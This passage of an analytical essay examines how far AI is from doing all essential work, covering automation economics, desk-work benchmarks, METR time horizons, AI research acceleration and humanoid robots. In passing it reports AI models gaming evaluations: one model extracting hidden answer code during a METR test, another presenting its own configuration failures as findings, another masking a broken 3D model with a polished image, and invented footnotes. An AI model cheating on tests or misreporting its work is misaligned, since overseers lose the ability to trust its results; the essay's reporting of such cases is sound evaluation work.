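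In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much AI could speed up research. He assumes a laboratory has a fixed budget, spends a third of it on equipment and other non-labour costs, and makes progress according to the harmonic mean of output across its tasks. If machines became infinitely good at only the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of what human researchers do, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be up to 225 times as fast, because the laboratory could spend almost its whole budget on the few tasks left to people.

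According to Jones, AI would need to take over at least half of the human research tasks to make progress ten times faster. If it took over 80%, machines ten times as productive as today's would be enough. He concludes that such a speedup requires "substantial but not complete automation". So "most" can be enough for someone asking when research will speed up, but not for someone asking whether it could go on without people. He cautions that in the wider economy, slow progress in some fields would again hold down the average, despite fast progress in others.

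AI doesn't need to match even most human capabilities to pose some dangers. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because damage to one link can do great harm. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

### When one bad step spoils the job

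In Kremer's version of the idea, the O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a job with ten steps, each done properly 90% of the time, comes out right only about 35% of the time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who has a fixed amount of time to divide between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They derive three results:

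- The value of automating one task depends on which others a firm has automated. In the ten-step job, perfecting the first step raises the success rate from 35% to 39%, while perfecting the last one, after all the others, raises it from 90% to 100%.
- Firms may automate several tasks at once or none, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly.
- Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

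Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI, which average over its tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. In Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer can give more care to strategy when AI takes over document review. But Gans says there might instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers, depending on how much demand grows as the price falls. He also warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once an employer could credibly automate the whole job.

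*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores a task by its weakest step instead of averaging the steps. If AI can do four of a task's five steps completely and the fifth not at all, the task scores zero instead of 80%. But the study uses a weighted average to combine tasks into occupations, so a job can still get a high score when one of its essential tasks scores zero.

### Doing without the skill

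All of this arithmetic is based on a fixed list of tasks, but engineers and firms have often made a human skill unnecessary by redesigning the process that required it.

Telephone operators used to ask callers whom they wanted and connect the lines by hand. The automatic exchanges that replaced them could not understand speech, but they didn't need to, because callers now dialled a number. Dockworkers knew how to fit sacks, barrels and crates into the hold of a ship. Cranes could not do that, but they could stack the goods once shipping companies packed them in steel boxes of standard sizes. Supermarket tills did not need to recognise a tin of soup either, because manufacturers began to print a barcode on it.

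Jones and Tonetti build this kind of change into their model. They define tasks by their purpose, such as tilling the soil, and treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A list of procedures would include handling an ox, which machines still can't do, even though they have been tilling the soil for a long time. If "all" is to mean all the capabilities that society depends on, it should therefore refer to a list of purposes.

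Redesign brings the date forward. Each capability stops being an obstacle when AI matches it or when someone finds a way around it, whichever comes first. Writing *M*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ for those two dates,

*T* = max over all *i* of min(*M*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)

If each of the ten capabilities has a 50% chance of being matched by 2035 and a separate 50% chance of being worked around, each has a 75% chance of no longer being an obstacle. If the ten are independent, the chance that none of them is an obstacle is about 6%, up from 0.1% when only matches count, so "all" remains unlikely.

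The new process can also create new tasks for people. A power company could bury its lines so that nobody had to climb poles, but a crew would then have to find and dig up faulty cables. It could put solar panels and batteries in every building, but someone would have to install and replace them. Redesign helps only if machines can do the new tasks sooner than the old ones. Jones and Tonetti observe that when every task is essential, adding new ones can easily reduce output.

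Redesign can also be slow. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* examines the American telephone company AT&T, which took nearly a century to automate the work of its operators. The new processes usually still left some work for people. Dialling gave callers part of the operator's job. Containers moved much of the packing from the docks to warehouses and factories, where people still do a lot of it. At self-service tills, customers do the scanning and an employee deals with errors.

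Firms also have to decide who does the remaining work. Gans describes a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital still needs people to consult with physicians and monitor the AI, and it could combine these tasks into one job or split them between two specialists. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he finds that studies that ignore such redesign can be wrong in either direction, so no simple correction will fix a forecast based on today's jobs.

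If AI can do most work but not all of it, the importance of the rest depends on what it is. Fortune (2026) reports on a Yale economist who separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from work that is not. He expects computing power to go to the bottlenecks first and people to keep many of the less important jobs. If he is right, people could still have plenty of work when machines alone could keep the power on. For the capabilities that society depends on, "all" would then have to cover every bottleneck but not every job.

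## How much of society's desk work can AI do now?

Desk work is any work a person can do with a computer and a phone, such as designing a chip, researching a lawsuit or deciding which power lines to repair first. AI now does many short desk tasks well enough that people can use the results unchanged. It still fails on most whole projects, though less often than it did a year ago.

### Whole projects

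The newest broad test, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026), gave AI agents long tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. Agents had up to eight hours per task and had to find the information they needed, which in finance meant searching thousands of files. The best agent scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

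AI may be able to do more than 12% of professional work. To track the strongest models, Kan and colleagues needed tasks that those models usually fail. The start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they also stand to gain when a test exposes something that models still have to learn. Safety filters also lowered some scores by intervening in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra ranks first. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, and deliberately left out government. Their list includes quantitative trading but not tax collection, which society would find much harder to do without.

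Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

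Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to measuring whether a customer would pay for the result. It uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, videos, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

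When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%. (The Decoder gave 16.1% for Fable 5, from an earlier count covering 218 of the projects.) Part of the rise may come from better equipment, because the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Providing this equipment seems a fair way to test what AI can do, but the models themselves may have improved less than sixfold.

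AI looks much more capable on OpenAI's GDPval, which compares the work of AI models and human professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had already matched the professionals, but argues that GDPval overstates how ready AI is to do these jobs. Researchers want benchmarks they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear endings, while real work is messier. The article also points out that AI has had little economic effect so far, but this is weaker evidence because firms can take years to adopt something that works.

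Ho's own trials are more persuasive. He asked AI agents to do three things that Epoch's staff had done:

- **Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code quickly made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model.
- **Write an article from supplied data.** Claude Opus 4.5 produced something readable, with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
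- **Copy a finished article from one website to another.** ChatGPT's agent managed the main text and then invented the footnotes.

The third task takes Ho about two hours and needs no expertise. He notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the tasks AI can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter when it has to work through a visual interface. A model that could handle five-hour programming tasks might manage only three minutes of clicking through windows. These trials used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Still, much essential office work depends on old software that someone has to click through.

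In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect real usefulness to rise with scores, but think even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital job, because the benchmarks' tasks are too self-contained.

Differences in the type of work probably explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Design, animation and 3D modelling make up much of the index, but hospitals and tax offices need little of this work. The index's 15.8% result may therefore understate AI's ability to do the desk work that society depends on, while parity on GDPval overstates it.

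### Short written tasks

The broadest evidence on ordinary office tasks comes from MIT FutureTech's *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The team took task descriptions from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to discard those where a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. They turned 6,648 of the remaining tasks into about 12,000 concrete examples and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers more than 60,000 times, on a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

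| Quality of the answer | Share of answers, all 41 models | Projection for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or more) | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models produced usable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The data stop there, so today's rate is probably higher. The projections for 2030 assume that progress continues at the same pace. Mertens and colleagues regard them as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

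The study has other limits besides its low bar for "minimally sufficient." Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers had to stay under 700 words, and the models could not open files, use office software or ask a colleague follow-up questions. In a real office, someone has to notice that a task needs doing, find out the facts and chase the people who have them, which may be most of the work. Models had their highest success rate, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, but that figure covers only the written part of those jobs.

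### How long a task AI can finish

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR gives a set of software tasks to skilled people, who know the field but are new to the particular task, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

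METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for an early version of the later Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR has too few long tasks to estimate reliably the task length at which the best models' success rate falls to 50%, because the estimate requires many tasks that a model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its February progress report described even this larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task. When that happens, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve and a few results from the longest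 tasks.

Even the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is a rough figure. In March, METR (2026) explained that the choice of tasks alone can often make a horizon too high or too low by a factor of two. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon by 40%, which would bring it to about seven hours.

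Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

The growth rate of horizons is also uncertain. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Horizons would more than triple in a year at the first rate and grow about seventeenfold at the second. Forecasters can therefore reach very different dates depending on which trend they extrapolate.

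METR has begun to rely on other tests as well. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument (METR, 2026). Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

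How well a task's length predicts its difficulty for AI depends on the kind of work. On the MIT study's tasks, AI's success rate falls from 60% to about 53% when a task is ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated this relationship for METR's software tasks, and by that estimate the same increase in length would lower success from 60% to about 34%. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finishes some that take people a long time in minutes.

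A flat curve can also make progress look faster than it is. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow more than fortyfold over the five quarters they studied, even though success on any particular task rose by only about ten percentage points. They therefore prefer to report success rates. Time horizons are useful for tracking software work, but we can infer little from a 12-hour horizon about whether AI could do a day and a half of a planner's or a lawyer's work.

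### Reliability

A 50% success rate is far too low for most work that society depends on. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons. If we assume that ratio and METR's type of curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
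| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the far end of the curve well. But the MIT study found a similar limit in office work. The longest task for which AI gave usable answers 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes during the period studied.

Small failure rates also add up. Suppose an office at a power company handles 50 written tasks a day, and AI does each one to a minimally sufficient standard 97% of the time, the top of the range that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030. If failures are independent, at least one task will fall short on 78% of days. People make mistakes too, and offices have ways to catch them, so the comparison that matters is between a whole office with people and one without them. None of these studies makes that comparison.

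How useful an AI is in an office also depends on things its average success rate doesn't measure. An AI that always fails at the same few tasks is easy to work with because people can do those tasks themselves, whereas one that fails at random needs checking every time. It helps too if the AI still gets the right answer when someone words the request differently, and if it expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, so that people know where to check.

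Some failures also do much more damage than others. While ChatGPT's agent was copying the article with the invented footnotes, Ho saw its cursor hover over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't send it, but a similar slip in a control room could black out a city. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's tests of whether models follow instructions, they broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, a record that would lose an employee access to anything important.

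### Learning on the job and checking the work

A new employee usually makes fewer mistakes after a few months, but current AI models seem much worse at this kind of learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues. Newer models may do better, but the evidence from real work isn't encouraging. When Ho gave Claude about forty comments on its article over two rounds, Claude fixed some problems and introduced others. Hong and colleagues describe a later test at Epoch in which Fable 5.1 received many examples of the organisation's charts and still produced one too cluttered to use.

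METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, so METR in effect compares AI with a skilled contractor on the first day. This largely leaves out the advantage of experience. Someone who had worked with the same software for ten years might need two hours for a task that takes the contractor ten. Essential services rely heavily on such experienced people, for example a grid planner who knows which substations flood, and AI would have to match them.

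Written notes could make up for some of this, but the planner may not think to mention a substation until the next flood, and an AI can't look up information that hasn't been recorded.

AI also does worse where it is hard to tell whether the work is good. Developers can train a model to program by running its code and rewarding it when the code works, but they have no such test for whether an article is good or a decision is wise. Ho gives this as one reason to expect slower progress in writing than in programming.

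Using AI to check AI's work doesn't yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges, on average, about older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which takes the same skills that AI workers lack. The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help track progress.

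This is a serious obstacle for a population of AIs without people. The AIs would have to catch plans for the power grid that look sound but won't work. If the AIs checking a plan miss the same errors as the AIs that wrote it, nobody may notice the problem until it causes a blackout.

### AI research

AI research is probably the desk work for which we have the most detailed evidence of what AI can do, because AI companies track how much their models help with their own research. It also matters more than most desk work, because faster AI research could lead to AI matching other human capabilities sooner.

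Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, a number it called very uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

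Several figures for Anthropic are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- **1.9 times** is the acceleration in scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- **1.7 times** is an earlier figure from the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.
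- **Up to 12 times** is how much faster employees guessed they could work with the latest model, in informal polls on Slack.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

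METR's assessment is the closest thing to an independent check on these figures, but outsiders can't fully verify it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

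Anthropic's threshold for extra safety measures is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company's August risk report placed its models below this threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her METR colleagues' report that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says he had expected this.

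Even if research has doubled in speed, it may still depend on people. In Benjamin Jones's model, machines can more than double progress without taking over any of the researchers' tasks. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and that its fully autonomous contributions are still minor, though METR saw signs that these would soon grow. These figures don't show whether AI research has reached even adequacy on Cotra's scale.

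Evidence from OpenAI suggests that AI is improving more slowly at real work than METR's benchmark implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He argues that the tasks AI can finish at these companies are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. He says the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

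Naam is right that data on real work deserve more weight than they usually get. But people choose which tasks to give an AI, so the data may partly measure how they like to work. A researcher may hand over an afternoon's work at a time, for example, because she wants to see the result before deciding what to do next. The figures also come from the companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparable detail. For now, it seems safe to say that AI does a large share of the programming and speeds up the research, while people still choose the direction and judge the results.

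### Which essential desk work has AI matched?

AI has probably matched ordinary workers at some short, well-specified tasks where someone supplies the facts and can easily check the result, such as making a simple chart or drafting a routine letter. These tasks take up a lot of office time. But few essential services would fail if these tasks alone went undone, because the people who now check the charts and letters could produce them.

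If AI has nearly matched humans at any essential work, it is probably programming. Hospitals, banks and power companies need programmers to keep their systems running, and AI can often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. But the tests favour AI because they use self-contained problems with automatic grading. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on less structured tasks. Maintaining a twenty-year-old payroll system is among the least structured programming work.

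Law, finance and engineering design look further off. AI drafts usable documents in all three, but law had the lowest success rate of any field in the MIT study, at just under 50%, and every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, which are longer. Only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero on GDPx's finance tasks. Chip design matters especially for self-sufficient AI. Claude Opus 5.5 led that part of GDPx, but its overall score of 12% gives no reason to think it could replace a design team.

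No one has measured how well AI does much of the desk work that society depends on. Running a benefits office, directing a hospital, balancing a power grid minute by minute and negotiating with a supplier who has missed a deadline all involve dealing with other people over weeks or years, which the major tests mostly leave out. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client or long-term evaluation, and the MIT study excludes work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people. Such work is hard to fit into a benchmark, and the lack of results is no reason to think that AI is good at it.

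In these tests, a person has also already decided what needs doing. If every desk worker at a power company vanished, nobody would tell the AI what to do. It would have to notice that a transformer order was late, find out why, and decide which town could wait for its transformer. A company could try this on a small scale by leaving one office to AI for a month while people watched and stepped in only to prevent harm. How often they had to step in would be better evidence of what AI can do on its own than any of the scores above.

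## How far are machines from doing the physical work?

Robots can now do many physical tasks they were trained for, but they often fail when the task or the surroundings are new. Companies shipped more humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but most of those robots entertain visitors, are used in research or collect data, and very few do work that society depends on.

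In June 2026, the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They discussed when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning it could keep running and growing if everyone died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and had written on Planned Obsolescence in January that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

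Most of this gap comes from physical work. Lee had said before the debate that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts about physical work come from years of reporting on robots. Six years ago he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, reliability and thin profits. He thinks driverless taxis are on a similar path. Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the rest took far longer than people expected. The cars now work, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build more of them and get permission to run them.

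These examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts of short timelines, but companies have a far stronger reason to automate a chip factory than to automate lunch delivery, which was never worth much money.

### Brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding robots back. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. Two researchers at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, make the same claim in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, although they have an obvious interest in saying so.

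Better evidence comes from machines that people control remotely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have used such machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The hardware was good enough for skilled work when a person controlled it. But these were mostly purpose-built machines used where people couldn't go, so they may have been slow and expensive by ordinary standards. A utility could test whether a robot's hardware is good enough for line work by having an experienced line worker operate it from the ground. If she could do her whole job that way, only the software would be missing.

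Recent tests of robot models also suggest that the software is a large part of the problem:

- **Trained tasks in changed surroundings.** *WLA³* (2026) trained a robot on demonstrations of six tasks and then changed the lighting, the background and the positions of objects. Its model succeeded 81.9% of the time, and a rival model, π0.5, about 66%.
- **One task with an object moved.** In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to put one shuttlecock on top of another. It succeeded in 21 of 30 trials in familiar conditions and 9 of 10 with a new colour, but in none of 10 with a new position. After further training by trial and error, it managed 7 of 10.
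- **Tasks without any specific training.** *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tried several general-purpose models, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. They did worse when something covered the object they needed, and none could keep track of an object that had gone out of sight.

The shuttlecock result favours Cotra, because the same robot went from 0 to 7 successes with no change to its body. Losing track of hidden objects is also a failure of memory. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a model with short-term and long-term memory, which it says can carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

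Still, all these tasks required little dexterity. They show that robots have trouble deciding how to move, but not whether a robot with perfect judgement could splice a cable. The models also fail in ways that would matter on a storm-damaged street. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a new camera angle or starting position usually reduces their success more than new lighting does. In *RoboLab* (2026), which uses 120 simulated tasks, the wording of an instruction affected success, and most models did worse as the scene became more cluttered.

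### Touch

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. Some athletic feats are fairly easy for robots. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that some robots ran faster than people at a half marathon for humanoids in Beijing in April 2026. Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply the right amount of force.

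The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, makes the fullest case for this view in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

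Brooks also doubts that companies can fix this by collecting more video. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images, he argues, partly because engineers already knew how to record them and pick out the parts that matter. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their humanoids on videos of people using their hands, but these videos don't record the forces involved. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investment.

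Events have weakened part of his case. In the essay, Brooks praised fifteen everyday challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had devised for humanoids. Holson thought peeling an orange by hand would be especially hard because, as IEEE Spectrum reports, it needs fingertip actions that are both forceful and precise. He believed home robots were about 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence attempted the challenges after giving its general model extra training on them. That suggests existing robot bodies can do more than Brooks and Holson thought. It doesn't address Brooks's other complaint, that a robot hand that performs one task on video usually can't do the next.

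Robots may also not need a human sense of touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the argument that robots could combine pressure sensors with infrared and other sensors, as driverless cars supplement cameras with lidar. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no feeling. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

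How much this matters depends on the job. Line workers often handle live wires through thick rubber gloves or with long insulated poles, so that part of the work can't require delicate fingertips. Finding a loose connector inside a dark cabinet may require them. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

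### Wear and repair

A robot also has to keep working. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. Few customers will want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Binder is more optimistic about costs. He estimates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour, and ran day and night, could pay for itself in six weeks. That price is plausible, since Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But the payback time depends heavily on the robot's hours and speed. If it worked eight hours a day at a third of human speed, it would do $560 worth of work a week and need just over a year to earn back its price. If it wore out after a year, it would lose money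 even before electricity and repairs.

Brooks doubts that robot prices can keep falling the way computer prices have. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says machines that lift real loads might shrink enough to cut their price by a factor of about four, and perhaps not even that. A fourfold fall would still matter a lot for a robot that was close to paying for itself.

Robot makers have made some progress on keeping robots running. IDC reports that robots at the Beijing race used liquid cooling to run for longer and batteries that crews could swap without shutting the robot down. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to daily work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan, and that round-the-clock retail work exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. AgiBot, the largest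 maker, told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Shipment figures are little help in judging reliability, because they count a robot that breaks after a month the same as one that lasts ten years.

### How fast could the numbers grow?

Estimates of humanoid robot production differ, but all show rapid growth. For 2025, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments (TechNode, 2026), Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and IDC counted more than 18,000 shipments. For the first half of 2026, counts range from 19,100 (TechNode, 2026) to IDC's nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Counterpoint's nine-month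 total passed 38,000 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*).

Few of these robots do essential work. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives this breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and producing training data | Over 60% |
| Serving and guiding visitors | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
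| Warehouses and logistics | 5% |

TechNode's report instead puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire out to dance at events. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and IT Home reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

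Company shipment targets may be too optimistic. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), but Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped only about 14,300 in the first nine months. More encouragingly, the Shanghai article also reports that AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but only one or two weeks for each copy.

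Cotra asked Lee whether, once robots had good enough bodies, it would be right to extrapolate a steady doubling of production. He agreed that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it starts, but doubted that it would solve the repair problem. The calculation is simple. Suppose factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly Counterpoint's projection, and annual output then doubles every year. Ignoring the few robots that already existed, the total after *n* more years is

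50,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ) = 50,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

This passes 10 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036. Slower doubling, or robots that last only two years, would give later dates:

| Output doubles every | 10 million, no wear | 100 million, no wear | 10 million, two-year life | 100 million, two-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2033 | 2036 | 2034 | 2037 |
| Two years | 2038 | 2045 | 2040 | 2047 |
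| Three years | 2043 | 2053 | 2047 | 2057 |

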